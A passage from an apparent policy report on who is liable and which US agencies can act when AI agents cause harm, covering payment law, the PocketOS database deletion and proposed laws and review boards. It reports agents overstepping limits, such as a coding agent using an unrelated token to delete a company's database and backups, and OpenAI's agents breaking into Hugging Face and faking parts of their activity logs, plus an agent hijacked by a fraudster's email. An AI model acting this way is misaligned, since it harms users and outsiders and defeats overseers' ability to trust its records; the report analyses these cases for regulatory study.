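The broker, the bank and the pharmacy each followed instructions sent from their customer's account. Their regulators might find nothing wrong with any of them, and no regulator would normally learn what happened at the other two businesses.

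The FTC comes closest to being a lead agency. The agent's maker is not a bank, so Section 5 covers its part in all four steps. But the FTC has no duty to take the case, would have to prove that the maker acted unfairly or deceptively, and could not easily get the woman's money back. She would have to work out what happened herself and report it separately to the FBI, her broker, her bank and her pharmacy.

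### Who bears the loss when the user granted access

Whether she can recover most of her loss depends on payment law, and much of payment law depends on who started the transfer. The answer already decides whether a bank must refund a customer tricked by a fraudster, and it is harder to determine when an agent is involved.

Regulation E, which implements the 1978 act on electronic payments, protects consumers only against unauthorized transfers. But under CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives someone access to her account is "fully liable" if that person does more than she allowed, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

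Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, so the software cannot be one. The woman would lose if a court saw the agent as her own tool, because she would then have started the transfer. She would also lose if it saw the agent's maker as the person to whom she gave access. Her best argument is that the fraudster started the transfer, since he had no authority. She could also compare herself to a customer tricked into revealing a login code, but the bank would reply that the fraudster never had her password and only sent an email.

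According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the division of liability between user and bank is largely settled, and a user who hands over her login details is generally responsible for the transactions that follow. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats the question as open, especially if an outsider has taken control of the agent. Goodwin is probably right about an agent that makes a mistake. Hijacking is a harder case, partly because the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorized, while the agent's maker holds much of the evidence. Chargeflow (2026), a payment-dispute company, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November.

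Her position is worse in this incident because the money left by wire. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.3 Coverage* explains that Regulation E excludes wires and most purchases and sales of securities through a broker. Under Article 4A, the state law on wires, she, like a business, generally bears the loss if the bank followed the agreed security procedure. She can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief did not get in through anyone or anything she controlled, but that would be difficult because he got in through her agent.

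New York's case against Citibank could change this. The CFPB had argued in *New York v. Citibank, N.A* that the exclusion covers only the bank-to-bank part of a wire that a consumer orders online. In January 2025, Judge Oetken refused to dismiss the whole case. An appeals court was due to hear arguments on April 6, 2026, according to Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers*, and the appeal was still pending a month later, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies to Online Wire* (2026). If New York wins, the woman would still have to show that the fraudster, not her agent, started the transfer.

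| How the $40,000 left | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| By wire, after the bank's agreed checks | The user |
| Through a payment app, because the agent misunderstood her | The user |
| Through a payment app, because of the fraudster's email; she told the bank within two business days | Unsettled: she could lose $50 or $40,000 |
| By credit card, for goods that never arrived | Usually the merchant |

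Federal law lets credit card holders dispute a purchase that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, and the card networks promise more protection than the law requires. But the Consumer Bankers Association warns that an AI agent looking for the cheapest way to pay may choose a newer method, such as a cryptocurrency, that lacks these protections.

The woman could also pursue the agent's maker. Goodwin considers this the real uncertainty, because no statute covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Suppose an agent books a flight that meets all its user's conditions but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user can argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition, and a court would have to examine the user's request and any records. Bankers and other participants at the association's 2025 symposium doubted that many consumers would bring such small claims.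 Lawsuits are expensive, and most online services require arbitration and prohibit class actions.

### The PocketOS database

A real incident in April 2026 caused business losses in a field with no obvious regulator. PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On April 24 the agent deleted PocketOS's main database, according to AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*.

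PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, explained in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how an agent deleted the company's data. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete data. Railway did not require confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume, so a single command deleted the data and its backups in nine seconds.

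PocketOS had to restore a backup that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data within about three days and changed its system so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

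No agency appears to have acted. Rental software and cloud storage don't require a license, data breach laws mainly cover stolen data, and California's law on advanced models covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. The FTC could ask whether Cursor's advertised guardrails or Railway's description of its backups misled a small business. Crane contacted lawyers and blamed Cursor and Railway, but put off the question of whether Anthropic was also responsible.

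He also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, much weaker than the record of the command itself, because a model generates such text afterwards and the text may not match what produced the action.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Victims like these may have to sue. In California, they could rely on *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Public.Law), the 2026 law that the nonprofit LASST cites against OpenAI. It stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, and it applies to users as well as everyone in the supply chain. So if the woman's agent had emptied a client's account instead of her own, she could not have blamed its autonomy either.

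The law firm Baker Botts accurately calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and point to the fault of others. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must still prove that the defendant failed to use "ordinary care or skill", the existing standard quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, and that this failure caused the loss.

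If the woman sued the agent's maker, the maker could argue that it had followed the industry's best practice against prompt injection, that a criminal caused the loss, and that she was careless to connect all her savings. It could not defend itself by blaming the agent. Suppose a jury decided that the fraudster was 50% at fault, the maker 30% and the woman 20%. In California, a defendant is generally liable for all of a victim's financial losses except the victim's own share, so she could collect 80% of the $44,000, or $35,200, from the maker.

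Her claim for the $40,000 may fail before that point, because California courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially when the two sides have a contract. The hospital bill is smaller but could be easier to sue over, because it follows from a physical injury. PocketOS would face the same obstacle, since it lost data and business and had contracts with its suppliers.

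### The argument that existing law is enough

Many lawyers and officials think agents need no new theory of responsibility. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, argues that agency, tort and contract law all point toward holding the people and companies behind an agent responsible. A 2000 federal law already allows automated "electronic agents" to form binding contracts if their actions are legally attributable to the person bound. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, agrees with the FTC's chairman that an agent is a tool. Someone chose the model, supplied the login details and decided which actions needed approval. He points out that the agent in the PocketOS case broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. That is true of the token's technical permissions, though Crane never meant the agent to have the token.

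Agents may also be easier to trace than people. Investigators in the robocall case had to work back through several companies to find Steve Kramer, whereas a well-designed agent records every message it reads and every command it sends. However, the reliability of these records depends on the company that keeps them, and OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face attack.

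The strongest point in favor of existing law is that a few developers make millions of agents. If one in 100,000 Muse accounts had an incident like the woman's, there would be about 100 victims and $4 million in stolen wire transfers. The cases might involve dozens of banks, each seeing only one or two odd payments. The agent's developer could spot the common cause and fix it for everyone, as Railway did for its customers after one deletion. This gives regulators one obvious place to look, which they never had with payment scams.

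All of this makes it likely that a court could eventually find a company responsible, but it doesn't require any agency to ask the maker for its records, or the maker to volunteer them. Gardhouse and colleagues find similar problems under the EU's AI Act, even though it is a single law written for AI. The Act relies on companies along the supply chain to inform one another, and splits enforcement between national authorities and a central office.

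### Five predictions and what would refute them

The predictions below cover harm that agents cause in the United States and that their makers did not intend. A fair test would be to check them against the first ten such incidents that lead to a public order, subpoena, charge or lawsuit by an authority, unless the table gives another test.

| Prediction | Cases for | Cases against | What would refute it |
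|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities with broad consumer protection laws act before specialist agencies | Character.AI; the 2026 break-ins | Robocall; Cruise; Knight | Specialists act first in most of the ten |
| Penalties fall on false statements more often than on the harm | Cruise; robocall | Knight | Most penalties are for weak controls or unsafe design, with no false statement |
| If they are different companies, the deployer pays before the developer | Robocall; flash crash | Character.AI | Developers pay first, or alone, in most such cases |
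| Laws that require intent fail | Flash crash seller; the break-ins so far | None yet | A company is convicted of hacking, or loses a final judgment for it, over access that nobody there directed |
| Users bear most losses from payments by their agents | Arup, by analogy | Refunds to some Zelle users | Banks or agents' makers repay more than half of reported losses |

Whether the first prediction holds depends on what the agent was doing. In the three cases that contradict it, the specialist regulator had a clear basis for acting: a telephone call, a driving permit or a broker's registration. A general-purpose agent doesn't need a permit. If its maker starts selling it as an investment adviser or a medical device, the SEC or FDA could well act first.

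The FTC's choices support the second. On the day it brought the Rytr case, it also brought one against DoNotPay over what that company claimed its AI could do. Andrew Ferguson backed the DoNotPay case, as Brinsa notes, but the FTC later canceled the Rytr order under his leadership. If this pattern continues, a company can lower its legal risk by promising less, without making its agents safer. California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI is the most important test because it is about the danger itself.

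The third prediction is the least certain. The toolmakers weren't penalized in the robocall and flash crash cases, but Google settled alongside Character.AI over a model that Google engineers had allegedly begun. The question of the toolmaker's responsibility doesn't arise for Muse or Dots if the same company develops the model and runs the agent. It matters for products like Cursor's, where PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic each controlled part of what happened.

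Laws that require intent have worked when a person or company meant to do the forbidden act, as Sarao did. Baker McKenzie describes a recent example in which a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent for entering password-protected parts of its site through customers' accounts. A judge found that the marketplace would probably win under the federal hacking law, and doubted that an agent automatically has its user's permission. The order against the developer is on hold during an appeal. Even if the order is upheld, it would not refute the prediction, because the developer built its agent to enter those accounts, whereas nobody at OpenAI is known to have told its agents to enter Hugging Face.

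The last prediction could prove wrong soonest. Banks and the companies that make agents both need customers to trust agents, and they could promise refunds without waiting for Congress, as the card networks did. The courts could also change the outcome. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. A court could decide that a fraudster who hijacks an agent has started the transfer himself. That ruling would protect users of payment apps, but under current law most people whose agents sent a wire would still bear the loss.

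## Proposals for closing the gaps

Proposed remedies range from leaving the law unchanged to creating a new agency. Congress has not passed any of the bills described below, and any still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Senate Democrats are debating how to legislate quickly in the next Congress. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that one senator wants a special committee for the purpose.

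### Enforcing the laws that already exist

In comments to the White House's science office, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommended "strategic forbearance", which means enforcing existing general laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while holding off on rules specific to AI. It argued that rules written too early may ban useful products, miss the real dangers and be hard to repeal, and that a government that waits can still regulate later. ICLE also wants the White House budget office to coordinate agencies' guidance on AI, and Congress to override state laws on how companies design and train models.

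ICLE's main precedent is private spaceflight. Congress let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) license launches and investigate accidents, but barred it from writing rules to protect passengers unless a serious incident occurred. ICLE credits this approach with helping a new industry grow. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the FAA could learn from every launch it licensed, while no agency has a similar view of an AI developer's internal tests. Waiting to regulate can also become a habit, as Congress has extended the bar on passenger safety rules several times, most recently to 2028.

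More enforcement would help where an agency has power it doesn't use, but not where the law leaves something out, as with the fund company's sale in the flash crash. Judges might fill such gaps by extending old principles to new facts. According to Roll Call, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to do this, but he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

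The plan to override state laws has the most organized opposition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked the Senate in a September letter for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits, with states free to go further (ARI, 2026). ICLE cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws could cost companies more than $1 trillion over a decade. That figure concerns privacy rather than AI, and it leaves out the laws' benefits to consumers. It also doesn't account for the harm of removing state AI laws, even though state attorneys general have been the most reliable backup when federal agencies did not act.

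### A single AI regulator, or one for the most advanced models

A new agency could cover products and companies that current statutes exclude. Supporters often point to the FDA, which can keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, studied the comparison in 2024 and concluded that the main lesson is how the FDA makes companies produce information. If Epic had needed similar approval, it would have had to test its sepsis model properly before hundreds of hospitals used it.

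Any new agency, however, would need its own jurisdictional trigger. If the trigger were "artificial intelligence", companies would argue over whether programs like Navinder Sarao's qualified, and the agency would share responsibility for sepsis alarms with the FDA and for robotaxis with NHTSA. It could take over those jobs, but then it would need its own doctors and car engineers. ICLE argues that no single framework can efficiently govern uses as different as factory inspection and medical diagnosis. A threshold based on a model's computing power would be a clearer trigger, but probably only one of the nine cases compared earlier, the Hugging Face break-in, involved models near such a threshold.

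Most recent proposals have this narrower scope. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded organization to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities before companies deploy them. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) explains that he modeled it partly on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. Testing could be voluntary at first and might later be required to sell a model in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body that would report to the SEC. A White House official said the administration was considering several proposals. The voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September relies instead on companies' own safety teams and outside auditors.

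Senators have proposed going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, a company could breach the duty of care without intent, as with the rule the SEC used against Knight Capital. A bill published by Senator Warner's office (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for testing before public release. Another, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department run the tests.

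Testing before release would have come too late for Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents broke in while OpenAI was still testing them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, proposed a better design to senators, in which evaluators embedded in the company would carry out mandatory evaluations during development and internal use.

The other worry about a body like FINRA is that the industry would fund its own supervisor. FINRA has real powers, including fining firms, but they depend on a federal law that requires most brokers to join and on the SEC's oversight. A voluntary body would have neither. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined AI rules in places that have no leading developer, including the European Union. Almost every evaluation body it identified lacked the power to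 act on its results.

### Putting one agency in the lead

A lead-agency rule addresses cases where several agencies could act but none has to. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The department would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that developers would also have to report incidents and build in the ability to slow or shut down their models.

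A lead agency can make the waiting problem worse if other agencies treat its silence as a reason to stay out. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the lead agency a deadline to open a case or hand it over, and by letting the other agencies keep their powers. Congress would also have to agree on who leads. The kill switch bill would put Homeland Security in charge, while Hawley and Blumenthal favor the Energy Department, Warner a new board, and Bessent a body under the SEC. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write security standards for AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Adopting all of these plans would fragment responsibility in new ways.

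Britain has tried coordination without a leader. Its Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has four members:

- the Competition and Markets Authority, which also protects consumers
- the Financial Conduct Authority
- the Information Commissioner's Office, which handles data protection
- Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety

The forum lets its members plan and do research together. It has no legal powers of its own, so it cannot demand a company's documents, impose a fine or make a member take a case.

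The law firm Ashurst's *DRCF* summarizes a paper on AI agents that the forum published in March 2026. The paper sorts systems into five levels of autonomy, from a "tool" that might summarize a document to a largely theoretical "autonomous actor". Many of the risks it discusses are familiar ones that agents make worse, but it treats others as new, including "action bundling", where an agent takes several legal and commercial steps in a single flow that the user never sees. The agent in the earlier example did this when it sold a woman's shares, wired the money away and canceled her prescription. Ashurst also describes a payment agent that commits fraud with personal data on a streaming service, which could involve all four regulators at once.

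The forum says responsibility is spread across model makers, system builders and deployers, which it calls a problem of "many hands". It holds that an agent's autonomy does not reduce anyone's legal accountability. Ashurst advises companies to map their suppliers and divide responsibility by contract. Contracts may settle whether PocketOS or Cursor pays, but they do not help an outsider such as Hugging Face.

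An American version of the British forum would be harder to run. The FTC and FCC roughly match two of the British members, but the Financial Conduct Authority's work is split among the SEC, the CFTC, the CFPB and others, and the United States has no general data protection agency. The British forum also has no medical regulator, so it would not cover the canceled prescription. Still, a forum needs no new statute, and it could have helped the agencies in the Cruise case compare information sooner.

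### An investigation board like the one for plane crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every US civil plane crash and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It can subpoena evidence and recommend changes, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules. Courts cannot admit its conclusions about the cause of an accident in a damages lawsuit, which gives companies less reason to fight over them. A similar board for AI could investigate an incident that spans several agencies without first deciding which one has jurisdiction.

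*How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) argues that the government must examine systemic failures to inform regulation. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a proposal for a standing body. The Department of Homeland Security set up a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. That board could not subpoena anyone, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone companies. A new board would need subpoena power and protection from dismissal, although the Supreme Court's decision on FTC commissioners makes that protection hard to guarantee.

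It would also need evidence that companies don't normally publish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of this evidence, and the table applies them to the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

| Evidence | What it includes | What it could clarify about PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and their times | What the agent had read before it sent the command |
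| System documents and access | The exact model version, recent changes, the software around the model | Whether an update had made the agent more likely to work around obstacles |
| Tool information | What each tool allowed, who granted access, any errors | How a token for managing web domains could delete data |

Investigators with access to the same version of the system could also rerun the incident. However, Ezell and colleagues warn that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behavior.

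The evidence may also be deleted before anyone investigates. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and kept nothing under its agreements with some customers. If someone found an agent's wrong payment on a statement six weeks later, the log could be gone. Keeping everything would create a privacy risk, so Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage only in riskier settings, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can use a shopping account.

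The number of AI incidents is a further difficulty. Plane crashes are rare enough to investigate individually, but Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. A board could study only a few incidents in depth and would need a steady flow of shorter reports to choose from.

### Wider incident reporting

The state laws on advanced models require few such reports, because their definitions mostly depend on death, injury or catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or expose a safety failure, even if nobody is hurt. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but other events could also qualify. Their proposal would also cover models that a company uses only internally,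 let an agency adjust the list of reportable events by rule, and give officials the power to investigate further.

Reporting requirements can add paperwork while a company's engineers are still trying to contain the problem. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice first and details later, with periodic reports for less urgent matters. They also warn against tying reports to a company's own risk assessments unless the law sets minimum requirements for those assessments, because a company could otherwise avoid having anything to report by looking less carefully.

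Reports help little if they stay with a state office that can't act on them. Arnold and Llerena therefore want states to share them with the federal government, though some state laws restrict this. Several federal bills would let the government collect information directly. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes one that covers models' dangerous capabilities. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports another that would require audits and transparency reports. A Senate bill to improve the tracking of AI incidents, listed in AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), was introduced on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in.

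The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader reporting duty. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But according to Faegre Drinker, the EU has postponed its main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents under a separate rule.

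Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidelines for Article 73 assume one faulty system and one event. They point to fuel stations in Germany, where prices rose as pricing algorithms reacted to one another without any agreement between the sellers. They also cite the 2010 flash crash. The high-frequency traders' programs seem to have worked normally while together making the fall worse, so a company asked to report a malfunction might have had none to report.

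Requiring a company to report an interaction is hard when it can see only its own side. Fernández Ashman and colleagues would open reporting to users, researchers and whistleblowers, who may notice what no single provider can. Officials would also have to combine reports of small incidents. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the EU and California laws, which found that neither law has a way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, and that neither requires near misses to be reported.

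### Making developers pay

Liability rules can help when nobody intended what an AI agent did. They also don't depend on a regulator, since victims can sue. The bill Hawley announced in September would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to people who use an agent to commit crimes. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

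How much such a law would change depends on what the victim has to prove.

| Standard | What the victim must prove about the developer | How it might apply to the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | It meant the agents to break in | No public evidence of this |
| Recklessness | It knew of a serious risk and ignored it | The alerts of June 27 and July 5 would help |
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care | Easier, though courts often reject claims for purely financial loss |
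| Strict liability | Its agents caused the loss | OpenAI has largely admitted this |

Suppose a hacking test has a 1% chance of causing $20 million in damage to outsiders, an expected cost of $200,000. If better containment would remove the risk for $150,000, a careful company would buy it, and one that did not could be negligent. If containment cost $300,000, the company could reasonably go without it, and under negligence law the victims would bear any loss. Under strict liability, the company would pay for any damage in both cases, so it would run the test only if the results were worth the risk to everyone.

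An earlier bill from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over harm they cause. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car, where parents can sue the manufacturer. The bill would settle whether an app counts as a product, which the Character.AI cases left open.

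Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy, and several Republicans at the September hearing worried about falling behind China. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the senators who favor liability answer that it gives companies more reason to prevent attacks by their agents. The sponsors are probably right about large developers, which can afford both better containment and damages. It is less clear whether they are right about small ones. Faegre Drinker reports that an organization that drafts standard insurance policies is considering exclusions for harm by AI agents. Without coverage for such harm, a small developer could go bankrupt after one serious incident and leave its victims with little compensation.

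### How the proposals would have changed earlier cases

| Proposal | A case it might have helped | A case it would hardly have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing existing law | Character.AI: the FTC could have challenged therapist characters' promises of privacy | Flash crash: the fund company broke no rule |
| An AI regulator that approves products | Epic: testing before hospitals relied on the model | Arup: criminals can misuse an approved video tool |
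| A lead agency with a duty to share evidence | Cruise: the DMV could have had the full video on October 3 instead of October 13 | Arup: all 15 payments had gone before anyone told the police |
| An investigation board | Hugging Face: an outside account of the warnings since May | Flash crash: SEC and CFTC staff investigated together anyway |
| Wider incident reporting | Hugging Face: a report on the agents' earlier escapes | Epic: Epic's own figures showed no failure to report |
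| Strict developer liability | Hugging Face: compensation without proof of carelessness | Robocall: the voice software worked as designed, and Kramer chose to misuse it |

Hugging Face appears three times in the middle column, but even a combination of proposals might not have prevented the break-in. If a federal law had required OpenAI to report the June 27 alert within 72 hours and the kill switch bill had been in force, Homeland Security would have known of the alert before the attack, and an official would have had the power to shut down a model that could cause a catastrophe. But OpenAI's own on-call staff had seen no reason to stop the test, and the official might easily have agreed with them.
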